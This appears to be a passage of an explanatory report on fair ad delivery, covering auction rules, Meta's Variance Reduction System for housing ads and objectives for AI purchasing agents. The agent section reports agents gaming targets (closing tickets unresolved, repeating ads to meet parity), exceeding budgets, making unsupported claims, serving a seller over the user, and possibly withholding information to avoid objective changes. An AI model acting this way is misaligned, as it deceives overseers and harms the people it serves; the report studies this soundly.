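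In its basic form, the rule reduces each ad's chance of appearing in proportion to one divided by its bid. Suppose three advertisers bid 6, 3 and 2 cents. Each ad starts with a 100% chance, so the chances have to fall by 200 percentage points in total, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The 6-cent ad loses 33 points and appears 67% of the time. The 3-cent ad loses 67 points and appears 33% of the time, and the 2-cent ad never appears. The average winning bid is 5 cents, compared with 6 cents when the highest bid always wins. With one 10-cent bid and a hundred 1-cent bids, the average is 9.1 cents.

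The guarantee covers pairs of people whom every advertiser values similarly. If no advertiser's values for the two people differ by more than a factor of λ, their chances of seeing any given ad differ by at most:

1 − 1/λ^(2ℓ)

The platform chooses ℓ. A small ℓ gives more even results, and a very large one comes close to letting the highest bid win. In the basic version, ℓ is 1, so if all values are within 10% of each other (λ = 1.1), the chances differ by at most 17 percentage points.

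Chawla and Jagadeesan prove that with ℓ = 1, the average winning bid is always at least three-quarters of the highest bid. The worst case is one high bidder facing many others who each bid half as much. The top ad then appears about half the time, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of the highest bid. In tests on the same Yahoo records, the rule kept over 92% of the highest possible value at its most even setting and over 98% at a looser one. Under the rule that the highest bid wins, at least 30% of pairs of keywords with similar bids had an advertiser who was certain to win one keyword and certain to lose the other.

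This design requires much less of the platform than limits on delivery do. The platform needs only the bids, and doesn't have to know anyone's group or decide who is similar to whom. An outside auditor would check that advertisers bid similarly for similar people.

But that division of labour leaves much of the price effect in place. In the example with the shop, the employer's ad would reach 55% of men and 46% of women, which is much closer than 100% of men and no women. If the shop bid 7 cents for women and nothing for men, the employer would reach all men and still 46% of women. The guarantee wouldn't apply, because the shop's values for men and women aren't similar. Advertisers that run out of money cause the same problem, because the rule treats a missing bid as a bid of zero.

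Small differences can also add up across ads. Suppose ten employers offer well-paid jobs, and Alice is 2 percentage points less likely than Bob to see each ad. She is then 20 points less likely to see at least one of these ads. Proportional allocation limits this total as well as the difference for each ad, but the inverse rule doesn't always limit the total.

### When people want different ads

So far, fairness has meant that equally qualified people have similar chances of seeing each ad. Requiring this in every ad category at once can make everyone worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally qualified for a job and equally creditworthy, but Alice is looking for a job and Bob wants a credit card. Strict fairness would give them the same chance of seeing each ad. If the platform showed each person one of the two ads at random, both would see the ad they wanted half the time. Both would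 be better off if Alice saw the job ad and Bob saw the credit card ad.

Chawla and colleagues also use a "jack of all trades" to show how large the loss can be. Suppose there are four categories of ad, four specialists who each qualify for a different one, and a fifth person, Jack, who qualifies for all four. Jack has one slot, so an even split gives him a 25% chance of seeing each ad. Each specialist is exactly as qualified as Jack in one category, so strict fairness also limits the specialist's chance of seeing that ad to 25%. Together, the five people see two relevant ads on average instead of five, and Jack gains nothing from the others' loss. With c categories, strict fairness can retain at most 2/(c + 1) of the value in this example, which is 40% for four categories and 20% for nine.

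An alternative is to ask people which ad categories they care about. The platform then guarantees that nobody else sees more ads from a person's chosen categories than that person does, a property called *envy-freeness*. Within each category, proportional allocation gives similar people a similar mix of ads, so one person doesn't see the well-paid jobs while another sees only the badly paid ones.

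In one version, the platform shows people only ads from the categories they chose and gives the slot to the highest bidder among them. This achieves the highest value possible within people's choices, though the platform may turn down higher bids from other categories. In a second version, the highest-bidding category keeps some chance of winning the slot even if the person didn't choose it. If people may choose one category, this version guarantees at least half of the highest possible value. If they may choose three, it guarantees a quarter, and no other rule can guarantee more without knowing who will arrive next. Dividing the slot among advertisers within a category reduces the value further.

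This design requires people to state their interests and the platform to sort ads into categories. Auditors must still check the bids within each category. The design suits people who are already looking for work, because when a woman chooses jobs, shops can't outbid employers to reach her. It does less for a campaign like the science careers ad, which also aims to inform people who might never have thought to ask for careers ads.

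### Taxing some impressions and subsidising others

A platform could change what some advertisers pay instead of changing how the auction picks a winner. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) models advertising as a *Fisher market*, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for scarce items and prices adjust until supply meets demand. The paper shows that taxes or subsidies can keep the outcome within chosen fairness limits. The platform can calculate these taxes or subsidies as the market runs, without knowing how much buyers privately value the items.

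The $14 example shows how this could work for one neutral buyer. Suppose the platform taxes that buyer 0.1 cents on each A impression and pays it a subsidy of 0.1 cents on each B impression. The buyer's software still buys the cheapest impressions, but now compares prices after the tax and subsidy. It buys A impressions priced up to 0.29 cents and B impressions priced up to 0.49 cents, and gets 2,873 of each. The tax collects $2.87, which exactly pays for the subsidy.

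The advertiser could get the same result, with the same loss of impressions, by setting two bids itself. With the subsidy, though, its software needs no parity target and no data on anyone's group. The platform needs the group data instead, and it also has to choose which advertisers get the subsidy. If shops received it too, they would bid 0.1 cents more for every B impression and cancel its effect.

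Peysakhovich and colleagues find that some fairness constraints from earlier work offer few guarantees about who ends up better or worse off. A platform would therefore have to check how each group fares instead of assuming that a constraint helps the group it is meant to help.

### Auctions full of automated bidders

Limits on delivery and the inverse rule work best when an advertiser's bids for a group are stable. That assumption is weaker now because automated bids also depend on the remaining budget and on what rivals are doing. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes automated bidding as the prevalent way to manage ad campaigns.

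A fixed adjustment can quickly stop working when bids change. Suppose the platform adds 1.1 cents to the employer's 6-cent bids for women, raising them to 7.1 cents, which beats the shop's 7 cents. By the afternoon, the employer's software has lowered its bids to 5.5 cents to save money. The employer still beats the shop's 5-cent bids for men, but its adjusted bid for women is 6.6 cents, which loses to the shop's 7 cents, so its ad again reaches only men.

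Inverse-proportional allocation has a similar weakness. If an advertiser's software halves its bids between morning and evening, it will bid twice as much for someone who arrives in the morning as for an identical person who arrives in the evening. With ℓ = 1, the guarantee then allows their chances of seeing an ad to differ by up to 75 percentage points. Taxes and subsidies suit automated bidders better because the software already responds to prices, but the platform would have to recalculate the amounts as budgets and rivals changed.

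Better predictions can also change who gets access to impressions. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) warns that better predictions can allow finer targeting and alter competition between advertisers, which may raise fairness concerns when the models use sensitive data. Finer targeting could increase or reduce a skew. Suppose the shop learns which women are likely to buy, and replaces its 7-cent bid for every woman with 10 cents for half of them and 4 cents for the rest. The employer, bidding 6 cents, now reaches half the women instead of none. The skew between men and women shrinks, but the women most likely to buy from the shop still never see the job ad.

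The Yahoo tests can't show how live bidders would respond, because they replayed bids that advertisers had placed years earlier under different rules. Meta's Variance Reduction System, by contrast, has operated in auctions where rivals' software keeps adjusting its bids.

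## Meta's system for correcting housing ads

Meta built its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to settle a housing discrimination case. In 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads, covering both how advertisers could choose their audience and how Facebook delivered the ads. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and that same month settled the case, which it called its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

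In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the law. It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. Its main commitment was to build software that would make the people who see a housing ad more like the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race. The settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had failed to agree on numerical targets. They agreed in January 2023, which set the term at four years, ending on 27 June 2026.

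Meta (2023) said the VRS resulted from more than a year of work with the two departments. The company said it couldn't wait for companies and researchers to agree on fairness in personalised advertising. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the system would substantially reduce the differences between eligible and actual audiences.

### Measuring an ad's skew

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to 500 men and 500 women. The VRS compares the ad's delivery with a benchmark that weights each person by how many ads of any kind they saw on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. If the men saw 400 ads each and the women saw 600 each, women account for 300,000 of the audience's 500,000 impressions. Their *eligible ratio* is therefore 60%, although they are half the audience.

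A group's *delivery ratio* is its share of the impressions of the landlord's own ad. If women get 480 of 1,000 impressions, their delivery ratio is 48%. Meta combines the two ratios in a measure it calls variance, which is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Women's delivery is 12 percentage points below their eligible ratio, and men's is 12 points above theirs. The variance is ½ × (12% + 12%) = 12%, so 120 of the 1,000 impressions would have to go to women instead of men to match the benchmark. An auditor who compared delivery with each gender's share of the people in the audience would find a gap of only 2 points.

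For race, Meta uses the same formula with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

The formula detects skew equally well whether prices or predictions cause it. In the $14 example, group B's eligible ratio would be 50% and its delivery ratio was 33%, a variance of 17%.

Meta takes people's gender from their profiles and leaves out impressions shown to anyone whose gender it doesn't know. It doesn't store users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta counts a person as a member of a group if BISG gives them at least a 50% chance of belonging to it. As in the audits described earlier, wrong labels tend to hide a skew, so the true racial skew of a housing ad is probably larger than the VRS measures.

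### Changing the bids

Once the landlord's ad is running, the VRS measures its variance repeatedly and adjusts its bids. Imana and colleagues explain that it does this by changing the bid in Meta's total value formula, using an extra number called the VRS multiplier:

total value = bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality

Suppose the landlord's bid times the estimated action rate is 5 cents, and ad quality adds 1 cent, for a total of 6 cents. The strongest rival ad scores 7 cents for a woman and 5 cents for a man, so only the man sees the landlord's ad. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 would raise the ad's score for the woman to 7.5 cents, enough to win. Multiplying it by 0.7 would lower the score for the man to 4.5 cents, so he would no longer see the ad. Either change reduces the variance, but only raising the bid shows the ad to another woman.

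A machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid. Meta trained it on past data to select the adjustment most likely to reduce the variance. The model receives the latest variance measurement and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the person who might see the ad. It isn't given the person's gender or race, but the embedding must contain clues to them, or the model couldn't raise bids for the right people.

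Landlords can't opt out of the VRS, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and rejects ones it finds without the label. They also can't see how the VRS changes their bids or what those changes cost.

### The targets and Meta's results

Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The department's letter to the court listed the targets in three stages (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, the share whose gender variance had to be within 10% rose from 82.6% in April 2023 to 87.2% in August and 91.7% in December.

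The table compares the final targets with the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024.

| Housing ads | Measure | Variance limit | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Gender | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Gender | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
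| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Gender | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Gender | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, calculated coverage figures that matched Meta's exactly. But it used impression counts that Meta supplied, so the match mostly shows that Meta did its arithmetic correctly.

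Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data and found that the results changed with the 50% threshold for race and with the random noise that Meta adds to its counts to protect privacy. Meta doesn't allow noise to push a count below zero, which can make the variance of an ad with few impressions look smaller than it is. Guidehouse judged Meta's choices reasonable and concluded that none of these issues affected compliance. Imana and colleagues point out, however, that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

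The targets reasonably allow some ads to miss the limits, because ads with few impressions can miss them by chance. If the benchmark is 50% women and each of an ad's 300 impressions is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the variance will exceed 5% about 8% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, that happens about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation when a large campaign misses the limit.

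### An outside test of the VRS

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad with and without it. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch on the VRS. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta would have required the housing label on both copies.

Each copy ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget and targeted a separate list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers ran each of the six ads on three pairs of lists to measure race and three to measure gender, which made 36 pairs in all.

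Without the VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender results are less informative because variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The researchers had to estimate the benchmark because Meta doesn't publish eligible ratios. They used the average delivery of the ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42% to Black users and 58% to white users. By itself this would be circular, since it assumes the VRS delivers ads in the right proportions. But the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists were about 43% Black, so the estimate is probably close.

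On average, the VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. A landlord whose budget would have reached 1,000 people without the VRS would reach about 900 with it.

Several features of the test limit what its cost figures show:

- Imana and colleagues chose some ads because they expected a strong skew, so an ordinary housing ad might need less correction and cost less to correct.
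- The two copies in each pair had different audiences to stop them competing with each other, so they could also have faced different rivals.
- All the audiences were in one state, the budgets were small, and the race tests covered only Black and white users.
- The researchers inferred race from region but didn't repeat the tests with the regions swapped, as earlier audits had done.
- The housing label could have affected delivery in some way other than by switching on the VRS.

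These problems are unlikely to explain why racial variance fell in all 18 pairs, but they make the 10% loss of reach only a rough estimate of how much reach other advertisers would lose.

### Weaker correction for job and credit ads

Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the VRS to US job and credit ads later that year. The settlement covers only housing, so Meta did this voluntarily and without the same binding targets.

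Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad with different labels on three audiences. The variances in the table are calculated from their estimate that the benchmark was 42% Black.

| Label on the ad | Black users' share of impressions | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

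The employment and credit labels removed only a small part of the skew, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for most housing ads. Meta may have set looser limits for these ads or adjusted their bids more slowly.

This matters for an employer like the electrical firm, which might assume that the VRS will balance its ad. But the evidence concerns race and comes from only one product and three audiences, so it doesn't show how far the VRS corrects a job ad that reaches too few women.

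### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

A platform could meet the settlement's targets without showing housing ads to more people in the group that was missing out. The targets are based on impressions, so showing an ad again to the same person counts as much as showing it to someone new. For example, if the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, the variance is zero when 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead, and Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, makes this one of her minimum standards for a fair system.

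Coverage also gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit, and Meta can choose which ones. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 32,900 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of those ads received 78.9% of the impressions. For the stricter 5% limit, the target for race lets 39% of ads exceed it, and the largest 39% received 90.3% of the impressions.

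These figures show what the rules permit, and they assume that impressions are as concentrated among housing ads as among political ads. There is no evidence that Meta exempts large ads. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence that it doesn't, since coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But those results don't separate ads with a few thousand impressions from ads with millions. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would close this gap in the rules.

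Small skews can also add up if they all favor the same group. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, and men get 55% of every housing ad's impressions. Each ad has a variance of 5%, so Meta would meet all its gender targets, but men would still see 22% more housing ads than women.

The targets also don't cover combinations of race and sex. An audience might have equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, who all see equally many ads. If a landlord's ad went only to the Black women and white men, it would have no variance by race or by sex, although half the audience would never see it. Ebadolahi notes that the VRS also doesn't address other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as disability and national origin.

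The benchmark itself has a weakness because it depends on past advertising. If Meta showed the women in the landlord's audience 400 ads a month instead of 600, their eligible ratio would fall from 60% to 50%. Meta could then show the landlord's ad to fewer women and still match the benchmark. Ebadolahi argues that a fairness target should not depend on earlier ad delivery in this way.

### Levelling down

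The targets limit the gap between groups but don't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. The VRS can therefore meet the targets by lowering bids for the group that sees the ad more, without winning more impressions for the other group.

Baumann and three colleagues simulated this problem in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024). According to Imana and colleagues, the simulations showed that fairness rules for ad delivery can lead to levelling down unless the platform shares the cost or the rules forbid a fall in total impressions. Because the simulations used simplified models of advertising, they show that levelling down can happen but not how often it happens on a real platform.

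The hair-product ad provides some evidence. In four of its six pairs, the VRS version reached fewer people in both groups than the version without it. In a fifth, the VRS version reached far fewer people in one group, without a matching gain in the other. The corrected version of the paper changes these results because the original miscalculated reach and cost for men. Imana and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their conclusions.

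A loss for both groups is worse than levelling down, and parity doesn't have to cause one, since it gave group B more impressions in the $14 example. The VRS may reach fewer people in both groups because it spends more on expensive impressions or shows the ad repeatedly to the same people. The different audiences for each pair could also explain some of the loss, especially with only six pairs.

Imana and colleagues propose two remedies. Meta could require the VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the ad would have received without it. Meta could also bear part of the cost by changing how it ranks or prices these ads. For example, when a higher multiplier helps the landlord's ad beat a rival that bid 7 cents, Meta could charge the landlord as though the rival had bid 6 cents. The landlord could then reach more people with the same budget, and Meta would earn less from the auction.

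The requirement would have to apply to the number of people reached in each group. If it only set a minimum number of impressions, a platform could meet it by showing ads repeatedly to the same people.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also compared the VRS with a simple budget split. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran them alongside one $20 campaign that used the VRS for the combined audience. They repeated this comparison for a total of 36 runs, with the same six ads as before.

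The split campaigns usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. This suggests that the loss of reach in the first test came at least partly from how Meta built the VRS, rather than from the goal of balancing delivery.

The result is compatible with that of the state agency's Google campaign, in which splitting the budget by gender raised costs, because a split can cost more than making no correction and still cost less than the VRS. Corpus and Koenecke compared their split with an uncorrected campaign, whereas Imana and colleagues compared theirs with the VRS. The Google study also measured the cost of impressions, while the Meta study measured the cost of reaching people.

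Imana and colleagues acknowledge that an equal budget split, like the $7 split in the earlier example, doesn't guarantee equal delivery. They present the split as evidence that Meta could do better, not as a finished replacement.

Landlords can't split their own budgets this way, because Meta's rules forbid targeting by gender and landlords rarely know the race of their audience. Meta could split the budgets using the estimates it already makes for the VRS, and it has software that divides an advertiser's budget between campaigns. A split would also be easier to audit, because the advertiser could see how much money went to each group and how many people it reached.

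Even a well-run split by race and sex wouldn't suit every advertiser. Corpus and Koenecke point out that some public agencies want to reach more speakers of a particular language, or to match the local population instead of Meta's users, and the VRS offers neither option. With a budget split, an advertiser could choose its own groups and benchmark where the platform's rules allowed.

### After the settlement expired

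The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. The court could enforce the settlement only during the term, so Meta's duty to meet the targets ended then too, unless the two sides obtained an extension. The Justice Department's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations also expired with the term.

Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the VRS still runs. In their June 2026 paper, Corpus and Koenecke describe it as operating, but the paper came out as the term was ending, so it doesn't cover what Meta did afterwards.

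Public reporting had stopped long before. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. It still listed no others in December 2025, although the settlement's timetable called for three more by then. The federal prosecutors' page, the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, had also not changed since January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews, because the settlement required it to send its reports to Meta and the department but didn't require it to publish them.

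Meta might have kept the system running anyway. It had already applied the VRS to job and credit ads without a court order, and had planned to extend it to ads for insurance and other financial products from early 2025. But the VRS corrected job and credit ads only weakly, which suggests that a voluntary version could do much less than the one the settlement required.

Outsiders can check whether the VRS still works for housing ads by repeating the test that Imana and colleagues designed. An auditor would run a non-housing ad that usually skews by race, with and without the housing label, on several pairs of balanced audiences. At $20 per ad, each pair would cost $40. If the labelled copies still came much closer to the makeup of the matched audience, the VRS would probably still be working. If both versions had the same skew, Meta would probably have switched the VRS off or weakened it.

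## Writing objectives for AI agents that compete on price

An *AI agent* is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, such as finding suppliers, haggling and paying. Suppose a council gives an agent a fixed sum and asks it to arrange as many home-insulation visits as possible across two districts. Homeowners in district B are renovating and pay builders more, so a visit there costs the council more. The agent therefore books most visits in district A, even though its objective counts every home equally, just as the neutral ad campaign's objective counts every impression equally.

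### What an objective leaves out

An objective ranks the possible results, but other buyers' bids determine which of them are cheap. If every rival bid for group B rises by 0.1 cents and nothing else about the $14 campaign changes, the software wins fewer B auctions and has money left over, so it raises its bid for everyone from 0.40 to 0.43 cents. It then wins 4,301 A impressions and 1,301 B impressions, and B's share falls from 33% to 23%.

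An auditor who compared the campaign's code, data and settings before and after rivals changed their bids would find no difference, because only the bids changed. If rivals bid the same for both groups, the code would show the ad to equal numbers of people in each, so a developer who tested it in such a market would see nothing wrong.

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract that can't cover every situation. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no provision for a hurricane that destroys the crop. People can't foresee every such event, and writing rules for them all would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. Similarly, an objective to get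 the most impressions for $14 has no provision for a rise in the price of showing ads to one group.

We expect a human agent to fill some of these gaps with common sense. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law gives human agents *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand a task to require. Their software example is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. They add that an agent shopping just after a bird-flu outbreak would have to weigh the high price of eggs against going without them.

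A price effect is harder to notice than a $31 box of eggs because every purchase looks like a bargain, and the harm comes from purchases the agent didn't make. The effect can also spread widely. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to deal with one by one, which repeats any systematic error across all those deals.

### What experiments with AI agents have measured

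*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each shopping agent is told to find a business that meets all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

The agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. They also chose worse from longer lists of businesses. When a search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An instruction that mentions only price and requirements could therefore favour fast sellers over cheaper ones. Newer models may compare offers more carefully.

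Results also depend on whose agent is stronger. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, with $100 each to spend. In two of the four versions of the market, the company randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus charged $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65 that Haiku sold for $38.

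People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. The sample was small and consisted of Anthropic staff, but the model seems to have mattered more than the style of the instructions.

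*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies for such inequality: offering everyone a basic agent and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. Neither would remove a price effect. Even if the council used equally good agents in both districts, builders would still cost more in district B.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. They told every buyer to get the lowest possible price, yet buyers with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts. The seller's model also affected discounts more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

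The closest evidence on competition comes from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), in which buyer agents did worse when the seller was a monopoly, whichever model they used. But the experiment had no rival buyers who wanted one group more than another.

Agents can also compete for things that have no price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, across five models and 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while the teams of agents achieved 30%.

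Another set took place in a fully booked clinic, where seeing an urgent patient in time required moving someone else's routine appointment. When Opus 5's teams missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked that patient for a later day. Choosing an open slot on a later day resembles buying a cheap impression, since in both cases the agent avoids the result that is harder to get.

None of these experiments compared two groups that were equally valuable to the agent but differed in what rivals would pay for them. No published study appears to have tested the price effect in AI agents, so the case for expecting it relies on arithmetic and on evidence from advertising. That case is strong for an agent that reliably buys the cheapest results, but weaker for one that takes the first offer, which won't favour the cheaper group if it ignores prices, although it may favour whoever replies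 fastest.

### Automated campaigns and ads in chatbots

The state agency's Google campaigns show how an advertiser's aim can be left out of the instructions given to bidding software. The agency wanted equal reach, but the marketing company it hired set Google's software only to get the most clicks in one campaign and the most conversions in the other, at a target of about $2.50 per conversion.

Men clicked more in the click campaign, and its delivery skewed towards men throughout. In the conversion campaign, Corpus and Koenecke found that women were slightly more likely to convert, but delivery didn't consistently favour them. Higher prices for showing ads to women could explain this, though the difference in conversion rates may have been too small to affect delivery.

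Ads in ChatGPT could have a price effect too, since the outcome of OpenAI's auction depends on rivals' bids as well as relevance. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to change careers, and the electrical firm wants to show her its job ad while a shoe shop wants to show her an ad for shoes. The shop might win if it bids enough. Relevance could help the job ad more here than in a social media feed, because her question is about work. It would help less if she asked for weekend ideas.

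That is an inference from how the auction works. No published study appears to have measured which groups see ads in chatbots or how much it costs to reach each group. An advertiser could start with the budget test described earlier, if it can find out who saw its ads or survey the people who responded.

A chatbot that shops for its user can produce a different kind of skew. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. A target for equal results wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent is serving someone other than its user.

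### Five ways to write the objective

The table compares five instructions for the $14 campaign before and after every rival bid for B rises by 0.1 cents. The separate budgets and the penalty are set to produce equal delivery before the rise.

| Instruction | B's share before | B's share after | Total impressions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the most impressions | 33% | 23% | 5,602 |
| Deliver equal impressions | 50% | 50% | 5,062 |
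| Spend $4.13 on A and $9.87 on B | 50% | 45% | 5,234 |
| Count each impression of gap as 0.26 impressions lost | 50% | 42% | 5,325 |
| Get the most impressions without using anyone's group | 33% | 23% | 5,602 |

A constraint on outcomes is the only one of these that keeps delivery equal, and it gives up the most impressions. An agent can also game it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. An agent that must deliver equal impressions could show the same ad repeatedly to a few people in B, a weakness that Meta's housing targets share. The constraint should therefore count people instead of impressions and set a minimum for each group. A strict constraint can become impossible to meet if one group gets too expensive, so the agent needs an instruction for that case.

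Separate budgets are easier to enforce, because a payment system can stop the agent from moving money between groups. They also cap the cost of the correction. But B's share falls as its price rises, so advertisers must keep updating the budgets, as Corpus and Koenecke conclude.

If the objective sets a price on the gap, the agent narrows the gap only while doing so costs less than that price. This suits an organisation that cares about balance but can't spend an unlimited amount on it. The organisation has to choose the price, though, and when B gets more expensive, the agent will accept a wider gap without reporting it.

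Some evidence suggests that agents act on preferences written into their objectives. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers who knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. Human sellers in such markets sometimes cheat, but the AI sellers cheated almost always or almost never, depending on their objective. Markets were by far the most efficient when the sellers' objectives included other people's outcomes. A penalty for unequal results might also work, but the study didn't test one.

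Limits on method forbid particular actions, such as using a person's gender. They don't correct a price effect (last row of the table), because the neutral campaign never used anyone's group. They work better when the harmful action is easy to name. In the clinic experiment, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to act on information from other callers, to book before ending the call, and not to offer urgent patients anything but a same-day visit. With Opus 5, the teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

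Agents don't always obey spending limits, however. In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers agreed to pay more than their budgets, despite instructions to reject such deals. An organisation should enforce a spending limit through its payment system as well as writing it into the instructions.

Anyone who gives an agent a duty to report and ask accepts that its objective is incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar practice in contracts called planned renegotiation, where both sides leave a term open and settle it when they know more. An ad campaign enters too many auctions a day, thousands of them, for its software to ask about each one, but the software can ask whether to keep paying for balance after prices change.

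Asking a person to decide takes time, and people may reject good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. The AI's proposals created more total benefit than people's own, but players who could edit or ignore the proposals often did, and lost some of that benefit. Still, a person should decide how much balance is worth, because prices can't determine that.

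The report should come from transaction records rather than the agent's own account. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI system that expects people to rewrite its objective may withhold information to prevent the change. Agents also make mistakes. When Paliskara and colleagues had teams of agents arrange group meals and trips, agents running Opus 5 made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs.

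Because each method fails differently, the safest objective combines several of them. For the $14 campaign, it could read:

- Get as many impressions as possible for $14 a day.
- Deliver at least 45% of them to B, and at least 2,000 to each group.
- If the 45% share would reduce the total by more than 10%, keep to the minimum of 2,000 and ask the campaign manager what to do.

At the original prices, the 45% share costs 2% of the total. If rivals' bids for B rise by 0.1 cents, it costs about 6%, and the software continues. If they rise by 0.2 cents, it costs about 13%, and the software refers the decision to the manager, who can add money, accept a lower share or keep paying for balance. The software must estimate what an uncorrected campaign would have bought, which it can do from recent prices and lost auctions where the platform reveals them.

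### When many agents correct at once

An objective that works for one buyer can work less well when others copy it. In the earlier example with two employers, the price of reaching B rose by almost a quarter when both insisted on equal delivery. If the employers also used the same model and the same daily report, their agents might raise their bids for B together, overshoot, and then lower them together.

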